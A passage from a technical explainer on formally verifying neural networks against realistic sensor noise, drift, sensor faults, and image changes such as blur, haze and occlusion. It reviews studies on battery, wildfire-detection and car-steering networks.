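| Random noise | standard deviation 0.014 | both sensors within limits 99.9% of the time | 0.05 |
| Rounding to steps of 0.02 | half a step | any | 0.01 |
| Position of the bracket | at most 0.06 out | any | 0.06 |
| Total | | | 0.30 |

Gaussian noise has no maximum, so the engineer must choose how often an error may exceed the limit. If each sensor is allowed half of the 0.1 per cent, the limit is 3.48 standard deviations, or about 0.05.

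A worst-case proof needs the sum of the individual error limits. Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which would give 0.13 here. This is a fair estimate of a typical error, since six independent errors rarely reach their limits together. But when a sensor has a large offset, is nearly due for recalibration and is working on a hot day, several of its errors stay close to their limits in every reading. Datasheet figures marked "typical" can't serve as limits, because many units exceed them.

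An engineer can set a limit on sensor error without assuming a bell curve by comparing the sensor with a more accurate instrument n times and taking the largest error as the limit. If the comparisons are independent and conditions stay the same, the next error has at most a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding that limit, so 999 comparisons give 99.9 per cent coverage. This figure is an average over all the sets of 999 errors the engineer might have recorded, and a set with unusually small errors would make the limit too narrow. The engineer needs 2,995 comparisons to be 95 per cent confident that the limit covers at least 99.9 per cent of errors.

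With several inputs, the engineer should divide each error by that input's standard deviation and record the largest result at each moment, which gives a joint limit for all the inputs. Even thousands of comparisons made with one sensor on one afternoon provide no evidence about drift, the effects of temperature or other sensors of the same model.

### Box, ellipsoid and zonotope

After finding the widths, the engineer still has to choose a shape for the errors. Here, c is the list of undisturbed input values and x is the list the network receives.

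- A **box** lets each input i differ from c by up to its own limit rᵢ, whatever the other inputs do.
- An **ellipsoid** contains every x for which (x − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − c) ≤ ρ². The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each error and the degree to which errors rise and fall together. For independent errors of equal size, the ellipsoid is a ball.
- A **zonotope** contains every x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ with each α between −1 and 1. Each v is an error direction, the pattern in which one cause moves all the inputs. A box is a zonotope with one direction per input.

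Bound propagation produces linear formulas w·x, with one weight per input, and the verifier must find the minimum of each over the input set. For a box, the minimum is w·c minus the sum of rᵢ|wᵢ|. For an ellipsoid it is w·c − ρ√(wᵀΣw), and for a zonotope it is w·c minus the sum of |w·vⱼ|. All three are quick to compute, and the differences in computational effort arise in the rest of the search.

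A box needs only a lower and an upper limit for each input, which every common tool accepts. An ellipsoid adds a quadratic constraint, which solvers built for linear constraints cannot take directly. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019) writes all three shapes as quadratic constraints and uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices. The matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, so the computation needed rises steeply with network size. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) carries a 95 per cent ellipsoid of Gaussian noise through a network in an example with two inputs and at most 50 hidden neurons. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) derives a condition under which the semidefinite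 method loses no precision on a ball of inputs, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

A zonotope is much easier to use. The engineer adds a linear layer that computes x from the α values before the network's first layer, and the verifier then works with an ordinary box over the α values. This workaround used to be necessary because, as Ladner and colleagues note, the first version of the competition's query language could not express linear constraints, such as a limit on the difference between two inputs. Version 2.0 can, and every benchmark in the 2026 main track was available in the new format.

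### The width for 1,250 pixels

Suppose a grey image of 25 by 50 pixels has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to each of its 1,250 values, and the box should contain 99.9 per cent of the noisy images. By the union bound, the chance that at least one pixel leaves the box is no more than the sum of the chances for the individual pixels. Each pixel may therefore leave with probability 0.001/1,250, or 8 in 10 million, which requires the box to extend about 4.94σ on either side of the pixel's original value. A box extending only 3σ would cover 99.7 per cent of the values at any one pixel but contain only 3.4 per cent of the images.

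Most of this box is far from any image the camera would produce. Its corners lie 4.94σ × √1,250, or about 175σ, from the centre, while 99.9 per cent of noise vectors lie within about 37.6σ. The noise would reach a corner only if every pixel hit its limit in the same frame, but the verifier has to prove the property for that case too.

A ball of radius 37.6σ excludes the box's corners, but it lets a single pixel move by 37.6σ if the others stay still. Which shape gives the tighter bound depends on the network. A score that adds up k pixels with equal weight can change by at most 4.94kσ over the box and 37.6√k·σ over the ball, so the box is tighter below about 58 pixels and the ball is tighter above that. The ball's bound is 7.6 times the box's if the score depends on one pixel, and the box's is 4.6 times the ball's if it depends on all 1,250. A verifier that accepts both constraints can use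 the overlap, which still covers 99.9 per cent of images if the team widens the box to 5.07σ and the ball to 37.7σ.

The ball also depends much more heavily than the box on the errors being independent. If the camera brightens every pixel by 0.5σ, the small shifts add up, and more than 99 per cent of noisy images fall outside the ball, while more than 99 per cent still fit in the box. The ball's radius was also calculated for normally distributed errors. An engineer who knew only that each error had mean zero and standard deviation σ would need a radius of about 1,118σ to guarantee the same coverage.

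### Errors that sensors share

In the toy network, h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the undisturbed readings are x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5. The property to verify is that h2 stays above 0. If the two sensors have independent errors of up to 0.3, the box contains (0.7, 0.8), where x1 − x2 = −0.1 and h2 = 0, so the property is false. If one bias b shifts both sensors, it cancels in x1 − x2, so h2 is 0.5 for every b and the property is true.

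Real errors are usually a mixture. In the datasheet example, only the bracket moves both readings together, by up to 0.06, which leaves each sensor with 0.24 of its own. The zonotope is

x1 = 1 + 0.06α₁ + 0.24α₂, x2 = 0.5 + 0.06α₁ + 0.24α₃.

x1 − x2 is at least 0.5 − 0.48 = 0.02, which is enough to prove the property even though the sensors share only a fifth of the error. As before, plain ranges for x1 and x2 would lose the cancellation, but multiplying the added layer into the network's first layer keeps it, because the coefficient of α₁ in x1 − x2 becomes 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.

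Correlation doesn't help with every property. For the earlier property, that the output y stays above 0, the lowest value of y is 0.4 whether the sensors share all of the error or none of it.

An engineer also needs a physical reason to treat an error as shared. Heat may make one sensor read high and another in the same housing read low. When in doubt, the box is the safe choice because it contains every correlated combination within the same limits. If the zonotope includes a link that the hardware doesn't have, the proof leaves out errors that can occur.

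### Drift, rounded readings and failed sensors

Drift acts as an offset in a single decision, as in the datasheet table, but forms a ramp over a series of readings. If a sensor may drift by up to d over 30 readings, a zonotope can model this with two parameters instead of 30, using one direction that rises steadily from 0 to d and another for the offset at the start. A drift that speeds up or reverses needs more directions or a small box around the ramp.

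Rounding adds half a step to the width, or a full step in one direction if the sensor truncates its readings. It also limits which inputs can reach the network. A counterexample that lies between two steps may therefore be spurious, and the engineer should check the nearest possible readings. With few inputs, one can test every combination of readings. In steps of 0.02, each toy sensor has 31 possible readings between its limits, so running the network on all 961 pairs shows whether the property holds, without a verifier. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation from the aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace, includes dense testing of the input range among the options for low-complexity systems.

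When a reading goes missing, the result depends on what the software puts in its place. If it substitutes 0 for x2 in the toy network, the readings (1, 0) give h1 = h2 = 1 and y = 0, which breaks the property that y stays above 0. Substituting 0 for x1 preserves the property, since y then equals x2, which is at least 0.2. None of these inputs lies in the noise box, so each possible failure needs its own input set. With 61 sensors, covering every way of losing up to two takes 1,892 sets, and up to three takes 37,882. An alternative is to let the failed sensor take any value in its range. This covers every substitute within that range, but the resulting set is often too wide for a proof.

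A stuck sensor is harder to model because its reading may look normal. If x2 freezes at 0.5 while the true distance falls to 0.1, the network still receives 0.5. A proof over the box around 0.5 would succeed without showing whether the output was right for a distance of 0.1. The query must include the true distance as a separate variable, and the property must compare the output with it. A construction used in one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe would work here. The benchmark's property compares the output of an aircraft taxiing controller with a formula computed from the controller's inputs, so its designers added a connection that carries the inputs past the network to the output.

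### One faulty sensor over a whole window

Many monitoring networks take a window of recent readings, so one faulty sensor can corrupt dozens of inputs. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, studied this problem in a network that estimates a battery's charge from five signals over 30 time steps. They represented the inputs by star sets, which are zonotopes that allow linear constraints linking the α values. For each of 100 consecutive windows, they checked whether the estimate stayed within 5 per cent of the true charge.

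| Noise on the battery signals | Size of noise | Windows proved, last step only | Windows proved, whole window | Average time, last step only | Average time, whole window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 10% of mean | 100% | 100% | 0.7 s | 21 s |
| All five signals | 1% of mean | 100% | 100% | 0.8 s | 36 s |
| All five signals | 2.5% of mean | 0% | 0% | 0.8 s | 59 s |

For one signal, verification took about 30 times as long with noise on the whole 30-step window as with noise on only the last step, and gave the same result. At 2.5 per cent noise on all signals, even the average overlap between the computed and permitted ranges was the same, 73.87 per cent, which suggests that the network makes almost no use of the earlier 29 steps. The method is incomplete, so a result of zero means that it proved nothing, not that it found counterexamples.

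The noise on all five signals also includes combinations that one faulty voltmeter could not cause. Two of the signals are voltage and average voltage. A constant bias in the voltmeter would shift both by the same amount, but a box allows one to be too high while the other is too low. Modeling the bias with one parameter that shifts both signals equally would exclude those cases and reduce the total number of parameters.

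On a second network, which predicts when a jet engine will fail, noise throughout the input window had more effect than noise at the last step alone. Pal and colleagues applied three increasing levels of noise to one sensor. They verified 13 per cent of windows at every level when only the last step was noisy, but the share fell from 13 to 8 per cent as the noise increased across all 30 steps. The 13 per cent is low partly because the network predicted the true remaining life poorly. The study left out noise on all 17 signals throughout the window, 510 values in total, because it took too long to compute.

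Collins Aerospace supplied the verification competition with a similar problem, in which three networks estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts such as bearings. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, describe the estimator and its properties. For the robustness queries, a script picks points from the test data and lets between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5 to 40 per cent. Other queries check whether the estimate moves in the right direction when an input shifts by 5 to 20 per cent, or whether it stays within an expected range for given input ranges. Ladner and colleagues report 62 queries in the 2026 competition, 45 true and 17 false, and seven tools solved them all.

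Queries on networks of this size are no longer difficult to solve, so the value of the result depends on whether the set matches a real fault. Sixteen values are too few to represent a sensor that is wrong throughout a 30-step window. A 40 per cent change is more like a fault than ordinary noise. The competition results combine all three kinds of query, so they don't show how much noise the networks can tolerate.

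The choice of test points also limits what the noise queries cover. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) replaces requirements over the whole input space with local ones around the test data, and leaves bounding what this misses to future work. Cofer calls resistance to small disturbances around data points "stability" and reserves "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the operational design domain. By these definitions, the Collins noise queries test stability, and testing robustness requires separate queries near the edge of the domain.

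These networks currently have a fairly modest role. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint project with Collins, their estimates support maintenance on the ground. But Cofer argues that the first networks used for the most safety-critical functions should be simple ones with few sensor inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum, and excludes images for now.

### A parking agent under lidar noise

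In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues checked a network that parks a simulated car. The network receives 305 lidar (laser-ranging) distances, from 61 beams in each of five successive frames, along with signals from the vehicle. For each of three situations with a risk of collision, they defined two dangerous commands, such as strong acceleration with a sharp left turn. On clean readings, the verifier Marabou confirmed that the network gave none of the six commands.

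They then added either Gaussian noise or "pixel noise", which replaces some readings entirely and can represent a dead beam or rain. Under Gaussian noise, one dangerous command occurred in up to 11 per cent of runs. In most tests, dangerous commands became more common as the noise increased, then became less common because the car increasingly stayed where it was. A proof of safety at a high noise level would therefore not imply safety at a lower one unless the set it covered also included the lower level. The choice of property also matters, because a network that never moves the car would pass all six checks.

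These percentages come from running each noisy test 1,000 times. Bellotti and colleagues left verifying input ranges to future work, so there is no proof yet for every reading within a noise limit. To get one, an engineer would need to decide how faults persist over time. A dead beam affects the same position in all five frames, while raindrops may strike different beams in each. The engineer would also need to convert the noise levels into distances. In one test the trend reversed at a noise intensity of 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the full scale represented 20 metres, 0.6 would be an error of 6 metres.

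### Common mistakes and how they show

Many tools ask for a single ε, so it is easy to use one radius for inputs in different units. For the battery network, a radius of 0.5 would mean half a volt on a cell that supplies about 4 volts, but only half a degree of temperature. This mistake shows up as a series of counterexamples that all push the same input to its limit while the others hardly matter. Percentages don't fully solve the problem. Five per cent of 0 is 0, so a temperature sensor would have no error at 0 °C and an error of 1.5 °C at 30 °C, and switching to kelvin would change both values.

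Adding noise after normalisation, which puts inputs on a common scale before they enter the network, causes a related problem. Naseer (2024), in *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks*, observes that most analyses disturb the normalised inputs, although real noise affects the raw ones. If the software divides each input by its standard deviation s, a raw error r becomes r/s. A normalised radius of 0.1 is therefore 1 °C for a temperature with s = 10 and 20 kPa for a pressure with s = 200. Converting the radius back into physical units shows whether it is realistic for each sensor. If the software computes the mean from the current window, a faulty reading also shifts all the other normalised values in that window, so the preprocessing has to be part of the verified network.

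If the uncertainty set is too wide, the verifier finds counterexamples almost everywhere or returns bounds that span the whole output range. Before concluding that the network is at fault, the engineer can check whether any network could satisfy the property. If a sensor can be off by 0.3 in either direction, two true values less than 0.6 apart can produce the same reading. If those values require different actions and no other input distinguishes them, no network can satisfy both requirements. The engineer then needs a better sensor, an additional measurement or a less demanding property. Shrinking the radius until the proof succeeds shows how much error the network provably tolerates, but a proof that succeeds only at 0.05 doesn't cover a sensor that can be off by 0.3.

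## Blur, lighting and weather

The linear layer that turns one shared bias into several sensor readings can also turn one physical quantity into a picture. An engineer writes the picture as a function g of a few parameters p, such as light strength or blur width, and builds g from operations the verifier already supports. The verifier then checks the combined network, f(g(p)), over a box of values for p. The verifier needs no special support for fog or blur, because g is just the first few layers of the network it receives.

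In the toy network, let x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5 now be the brightness of two pixels, and let the light fade by up to 60 per cent. The added layer has one input, s, which runs from 0 to 0.6, and computes

x1 = 1 − s, x2 = 0.5 − 0.5s.

Suppose the property is that h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) stays above 0, meaning that the first pixel stays brighter than the second. Since x1 − x2 = 0.5 − 0.5s, h2 is always at least 0.2, so the property holds. A pixel box covering the same changes lets x1 vary from 0.4 to 1 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.5 independently. The box contains (0.4, 0.5), where the first pixel is darker, so the property does not hold over the whole box.

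### From lists of pictures to added layers

An early tool, VeriVis, obtained guarantees of this kind without adding any layers. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* that a transformation can produce only finitely many versions of a digital picture. If pixels take whole values from 0 to 255, adding a constant to all of them can produce at most 511 pictures, one for each shift from −255 to 255, and VeriVis runs the network on every one. Changing the contrast, which multiplies the pixels by a constant, needs at most 65,536 runs. Smoothing needs one run per kernel size, and a patch that hides part of the picture needs one per position. VeriVis does not need access to the network's weights, so Pei and colleagues could also check commercial vision services. On average, they verified a property for 31.7 per cent of the test pictures.

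Enumeration becomes expensive when conditions combine. Varying brightness and contrast together could take 511 × 65,536 runs, about 33 million for each picture.

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, replaced the list with layers. Their tool, Semantify-NN, writes a change of brightness b and contrast c as

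x′ = ReLU((1 + c)·x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)·x + b − 1).

The two ReLUs keep the result between 0 and 1. The contrast multiplies the original pixel x, but x is constant within each query, so the expression inside the ReLUs is linear in b and c.

Their results for lightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), show the effects of the added layer and of splitting separately. They are averages for one CIFAR-10 network.

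| Method | Change in lightness |
|---|---|
| Proved with a pixel box | 0.0004 |
| Proved with a pixel box that gives each pixel its own range | 0.001 |
| Proved with the added layer | 0.047 |
| Proved with the added layer and a split range | 0.244 |
| Smallest change found to alter the label | 0.263 |

The second and third methods allow each pixel the same range, so the nearly fiftyfold gain between them comes from tying the pixels together. Splitting adds another factor of five because it reduces the number of unrealistic pictures that the bounds must cover. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a single pass of straight-line bounds shows that a set of pictures is safe, it also shows that every mixture of those pictures is safe. If the pictures lie along a straight line, their mixtures lie on the same line, so there is nothing extra to cover. But lightness follows a bent path, and mixtures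 of its two ends can be pictures that no change of lightness would produce. Splitting the path into short, nearly straight pieces removes most of these pictures.

### Haze and contrast

For haze, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, blend each pixel with a fog colour C:

x′ = (1 − s)·x + s·C.

They verified this for two small networks that read speed-limit signs, using 30 pictures. The size of the largest safe pixel box did not reliably predict how much haze a network could withstand. On one picture, a pixel change of 0.002 could alter the first network's label, while the second network withstood changes up to 0.006. Yet the first network kept its label in haze up to s = 0.623, and the second only up to 0.525. On another picture, the two networks had the same pixel limit, but one withstood twice as much haze.

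For all 30 pictures, a simple search that ran the network at different haze levels found the same limit as the verifier. When only one parameter varies, testing is often a good way to find failures. The proof also guarantees that no haze thinner than the limit causes a failure.

At s = 1 every sign becomes the same plain sheet of colour. Two larger networks in the study classified this sheet as one particular speed limit, so signs with that limit seemed almost immune to haze. A proof that these signs keep their label in full haze would show only how the network classifies a blank image. The range of s should end where a person could no longer read the sign.

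Paterson and colleagues verified haze but only tested contrast and blur. Their contrast formula divides by 1 − ε, where ε is the strength, and so isn't linear in ε. A change of variable solves this. With k = 1/(1 − ε), the formula becomes

x′ = 0.5 + k·(x − 0.5),

still cut off at 0 and 1, and strengths from 0 to 0.5 become values of k from 1 to 2. A similar trick works when the fog's shade of grey is uncertain too, which makes s·C a product of two unknowns. The engineer can replace the product with a new variable u and require that u lie between s times the darkest shade and s times the lightest. Both limits are linear constraints, and the set contains exactly the same pictures as before.

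A uniform haze model assumes that everything in the scene is equally far away. In the usual physical model, named after Koschmieder, an object at distance d keeps a share t = e^(−βd) of its contrast, where β is the density of the fog. A pixel with clear-weather value x becomes t·x + (1 − t)·C, where C is the colour of the fog, so distant objects fade first. To use this model, the engineer needs the distance to the object shown in each pixel, and the verifier has to bound an exponential curve between straight lines.

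### Blur kernels

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels, and the table of weights is called the kernel. For a camera that shakes diagonally, a 3-by-3 kernel gives weights of 1/3 each to the centre pixel and two opposite corners. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, introduce a strength z that changes every weight linearly between the sharp picture (z = 0) and the full blur (z = 1). The centre weight is 1 − 2z/3 and each corner weight is z/3. If the centre pixel is 0.9 and the two corners are 0.3, the blurred value is 0.9 − 0.4z. The blurred values of all the pixels form one linear layer whose only input is z.

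An older method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed covered every kernel with weights between 0 and 1 by letting each pixel vary between the smallest and largest values in its neighbourhood, which amounts to a pixel box. Brückner and Lomuscio report that this method's verified accuracy on small classifiers was between 0 and 30 per cent even for 3-by-3 kernels, and that it proved nothing on the networks in their own comparison. Brückner and Lomuscio's method proved most properties for small kernels and low strengths, but far fewer for strong blurs.

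At z = 0.5 the picture is the average of the sharp picture and the fully blurred one, and whether a camera could take it depends on the kernel. If the camera moves sideways during the exposure and spreads each pixel's light evenly over a width of w pixels, then for w between 1 and 3 the centre pixel has weight 1/w and its two neighbours have (w − 1)/(2w) each. Blending the sharp picture with a three-pixel blur can produce exactly these weights, so the blend covers every width from 1 to 3.

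If a blend goes straight from a sharp image to a five-pixel blur, no value of z produces a real three-pixel blur, which gives three pixels a weight of one third each. Halfway along, the blend gives the centre pixel a weight of 0.6 and the other four 0.1 each, which looks like a sharp picture with a faint smear. Verifying in two steps, first from sharp to three pixels and then from three to five, fixes this because the weights are again exact within each step.

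### Occlusion

A patch of dirt or tape can sit anywhere on the picture, and its position is hard to express as a range of pixel values. *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) encodes the position with ReLUs in layers added to the network. A patch that starts at column a and is w pixels wide covers columns a to a + w − 1. For each column i, one ReLU measures how far i falls below a, and another how far it exceeds a + w − 1. Subtracting both from 1, and replacing a negative result with 0, gives 1 for a column the patch covers, 0 for one it misses, and a fraction for one it partly covers. The same steps give a value for each row. For each pixel, the added layers then sum its row and column values, subtract 1, replace a negative result with 0, and use the result as the share of the pixel that the patch hides.

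One of their examples is a four-pixel image, with values 0.4 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.55 and 0.72 in the bottom row, and a black patch one pixel in size. If the patch sits on the top right pixel, 0.6 becomes 0. If it slides down half a pixel, the right-hand pixels become 0.3 and 0.36.

The encoding is less accurate when the patch lies between pixels in both directions. If a one-pixel patch sits halfway between pixels both across and down, the encoding gives a hidden share of 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the patch vanishes, whereas a real one would cover a quarter of each of four pixels. The true share is the row figure times the column figure, which ReLUs cannot compute exactly. The two formulas differ by at most 0.25, and for a larger patch they differ only at its corners. An engineer could therefore add an error of up to 0.25 to the hidden share of the corner pixels.

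If the patch moves only in whole pixels and has a fixed colour, enumeration is simpler. Mohapatra and colleagues enumerated the positions in less than two seconds per network. The extra layers are useful for positions between whole pixels, and for patches that change each pixel they cover by a different amount. Guo and colleagues tested patches that change pixels by different amounts on 30 handwritten digits, with a network of 600 ReLUs. When a 2-by-2 patch could change pixels by up to 0.05, they proved 28 of the 30 labels stable. With a 5-by-5 patch and changes of up to 0.4, they proved only 8 stable.

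### A wildfire detector

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to an airborne wildfire detector from Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company. One network finds suspicious spots in infrared video. A second network, with 92,481 parameters, scores each spot from two crops of 25 by 25 pixels, one from before the suspected fire and one from the current frame. The system raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Refaeli and colleagues took background crops from real flights, added an artificial fire to the current frame, and used α,β-CROWN to check two properties of the second network.

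| | Fire intensity | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 | 4 |
| Proved | 1,134 (56%) | 548 (27%) |
| Refuted | 877 (44%) | 212 (11%) |
| Timed out | 0 | 1,251 (62%) |
| Average time for a proof | 237 s | 8,014 s |
| Average time for a counterexample | 212 s | 44 s |

The first property is that a brighter fire should not get a lower score. The added layer computes b + s·t, where b is the background, t is the fire's pattern and s scales the fire's brightness. The score for any s from 1 to 2 must be at least the score for s = 1.

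The query has no margin because the two sides of the inequality are equal at s = 1. A drop of a millionth in the score counts as a counterexample, just as a missed fire would, so the 44 per cent failure rate may be less alarming than it sounds. Refaeli and colleagues don't report how far the scores fell, or whether any fell below τ. Allowing a small drop, or requiring only that the score stay above τ, would separate the harmless cases from the dangerous ones.

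The property is also too weak because it compares each score only with the score at s = 1. A score that climbed from 0.6 to 0.9 as the fire brightened and then dropped to 0.7 would pass. Ruling this out requires a query that applies the network to two intensities and compares the results. Ladner and colleagues note that version 2.0 of the competition's query language allows such queries.

The second property concerns the camera. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its energy over about 5 by 5 pixels in a pattern that differs slightly between sensors of the same model. The pattern depends on four parameters: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the pixel, the width of the blur, and the intensity. The score must stay at or above τ for every combination of these parameters in the box.

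The manufacturer's blur function contains operations that verifiers do not support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a network with 18,521 parameters to imitate it. The combined network takes the four parameters, generates a 5-by-5 patch, inserts it into the background and runs the detector.

The paper gives inconsistent numbers of blur queries. It describes a subset of 1,698 backgrounds in one place, but the results table and the text beside it each add up to 2,011, the total used for the percentages above. The paper's overall average of 2,188 seconds per blur query counts every timeout as zero seconds. Counting each timeout at its four-hour limit raises the average to about 11,100 seconds, or three hours.

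Four parameters are harder to search than one, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect because the blur queries also include a second network. Fixing the intensity would make the blur queries easier by leaving only three parameters to search. If the score for any given blur were lowest at the minimum intensity, the verifier would need to check only that intensity. The 877 counterexamples show that the current detector doesn't meet this condition for many backgrounds.

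### Adding the blur network's error

The 548 proofs hold for the blurs that the imitation network generates. Refaeli and colleagues compared this network with the manufacturer's function on held-out examples and found errors below the sensor's noise floor, which they consider negligible. That argument would be stronger if the proofs allowed for sensor noise, but each query uses one recorded background and adds no noise to it. The proofs therefore cover neither sensor noise nor the imitation network's errors.

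The direct remedy is an error term. Let B(p) be the generated patch and e a list of 25 errors, one per pixel, each between −η and η. The property becomes

f(E(B(p) + e)) ≥ τ for every p in the parameter box and every such e,

where E inserts the patch into the background. If the imitation never differs from the manufacturer's function by more than η at any pixel, this proof covers the manufacturer's function too. The cost is that the query now has 29 inputs instead of four.

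In the dimming example, errors of up to η on each pixel can reduce the margin x1 − x2 to 0.2 − 2η, so the property still holds for any η below 0.1.

A version that needs less computation keeps the four inputs and raises the threshold. If a change of η in every patch pixel can move the score by at most 0.02, we only need to prove that the score without the error term stays above τ + 0.02. The 0.02 figure requires a separate bound on the detector's sensitivity.

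Either way, η has to hold over the whole box, and the largest error on a held-out sample can underestimate the largest error in the box. One could compute the error on a grid and add an allowance for how fast both functions can change between grid points. With 21 values per parameter, the grid has 194,481 points, few enough to evaluate for a network this small. To check a counterexample, the engineer runs the manufacturer's function on the four parameters the verifier returns, then runs the detector on the resulting patch.

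### Steering through fog, night and low sun

A formula or an imitation network is unnecessary if a simulator can render the same view twice. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to capture a clear frame and a degraded frame from the same camera position. They then blended the two:

x(s) = clear + s·(degraded − clear), with s from 0 to 1.

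This is one linear layer with one input, and it reproduces the rendered condition exactly at s = 1.

They trained two steering networks for each of two roads, a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter corners. They trained one network in each pair on clear images only and the other on clear, fog, night and low-sun images. The four networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. Each drove three laps per condition at a constant 8.94 metres per second (20 miles per hour), and failed if the car left its lane.

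To connect steering with leaving the lane, Ghalan and colleagues worked out how large a steering error the car can tolerate:

- The lane is 3.500 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves (3.500 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m on each side.
- A constant steering error Δ, in radians, turns a car with speed v and wheelbase L at a rate of vΔ/L, so after t seconds its heading is off by vΔt/L.
- The car then drifts sideways at v²Δt/L, and over T seconds it moves v²T²Δ/(2L).
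- With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, the drift is 45.5 m per radian. Setting it equal to 0.668 m gives Δ = 0.0147 radians, or 0.84°.
- The network expresses steering as a fraction of 70°, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

T is how long an error lasts before the car corrects it. Ghalan and colleagues set T to 1.85 seconds based on the steering errors at which highway laps began to fail, and used the same value for the arterial road.

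At points along the route, the verifier bounded how far the blend could move the steering from its value on the clear frame. It divided the strength range into 16 sub-intervals and took the worst bound. With only four sub-intervals, the bound for one case was 1.07 times the tolerance. The test averaged these deviations along the route and certified the network if the average stayed within 0.0120 for every choice of strengths.

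| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | drove cleanly, certified | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Highway, all conditions | drove cleanly, certified | drove cleanly, certified | drove cleanly, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | left lane, refused | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Arterial, all conditions | drove cleanly, refused | drove cleanly, refused | drove cleanly, certified |

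The table omits the four clear-weather cases, where the deviation is zero by definition. The verdict matches the driving in ten of the other twelve cases, with six of six matching on the highway and four of six on the arterial road. The highway matches are weaker evidence because Ghalan and colleagues used highway laps to set T, though they found that the highway verdicts hold over a 1.7-fold range of T. They fitted nothing on the arterial road.

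The certified arterial case also came closest to failing. In low sun the car used all 0.67 m of its room, while at night, which the test did not certify, it used 0.30 m. One reason is that the test measures the change from clear-weather steering and assumes that the car starts in the middle of its lane. This network already strayed by up to 0.40 m in clear weather, so the room left for further error could be much smaller than 0.67 m.

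Averaging over the whole route can also hide failures. The tolerance applies to an error lasting 1.85 seconds, and the sampled points are 1.6 seconds apart, so the error that takes the car out of its lane may span only one or two of the arterial road's 133 points. If the steering were off by five times the tolerance at ten consecutive points and perfect elsewhere, the average error would be only 0.38 times the tolerance. Judging by the single worst frame, on the other hand, rejected networks that drove cleanly. A moving average over a few seconds would be closer to the derivation, but it would still not account for feedback, since a car that drifts sees different images from the ones captured.

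### Failures at intermediate strengths

Ghalan and colleagues found that the arterial network trained only on clear images had an average steering error of 0.69 of the tolerance in full-strength fog and 0.37 in full-strength low sun, so a check of the rendered conditions alone would have passed both. The worst errors were at intermediate strengths, 1.01 times the tolerance at s = 0.41 for fog and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 for low sun. The car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. They conclude that the network failed at strengths between the test cases.

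But the laps that failed were all driven at full strength (s = 1), where the method's own measure was within tolerance, so an error that appears at s = 0.41 cannot by itself explain why the car left its lane. The refusals matched the outcome, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Averaging may have hidden a bad corner. This network also strayed by up to 0.42 m on clear laps, which leaves 37 per cent of the room. If the extra error acted at the same place and in the same direction, 0.69 of the tolerance would be more than enough to push the car out, and 0.37 would be almost exactly enough.

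The fog result, 1.01, is also very close to the limit of 1. Because the tolerance depends on 1/T², shortening T from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds would bring the result just under 1. The low-sun result, 1.87, is much further above the limit.

Even if the network does fail on the intermediate blended images, those images may not look like thinner fog. The table gives the contrast that objects keep at two distances in the Koschmieder model, for fog with a density of β = 0.03 per metre.

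| | 10 m away | 100 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Full fog | 74% | 5% |
| Fog half as dense | 86% | 22% |
| Blend, s = 0.5 | 87% | 52% |
| Blend, s = 0.82 | 79% | 22% |

No single s makes the blend match the thinner fog at all distances. At s = 0.5 it matches nearby but leaves distant objects far too clear, while at s = 0.82 it matches in the distance but makes nearby objects too faint. The other conditions have similar problems. For example, CARLA switches on the headlights at night, so the halfway blend shows a daylit road with faint headlight beams, whereas in reality the daylight fades before the beams come on at full power.

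Ghalan and colleagues tried a Koschmieder formula for fog. It matched the rendered images of the road fairly well, accounting for about 85 per cent of the variation in pixel values (R² = 0.848). They rejected it because the formula's fog changed the network's steering far more than the rendered fog did. The remaining 15 per cent evidently included details that matter for steering, so comparing images is not enough to test a fog model. Testing one also requires comparing the network's outputs, and repeating that comparison after retraining.

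At s = 1 the blend is the rendered image, so it passes this test, but the study does not apply the test at s = 0.41 or 0.60. The test would be simple to run for fog. An engineer could render fog at several densities, compare the steering on each render with the steering on the nearest blends, and drive the laps. If the blends are poor, the engineer can instead blend between neighbouring renders, from clear to thin fog and from thin to thicker fog, and add an error term for the largest remaining pixel difference. Ghalan and colleagues plan further driving tests at intermediate strengths.

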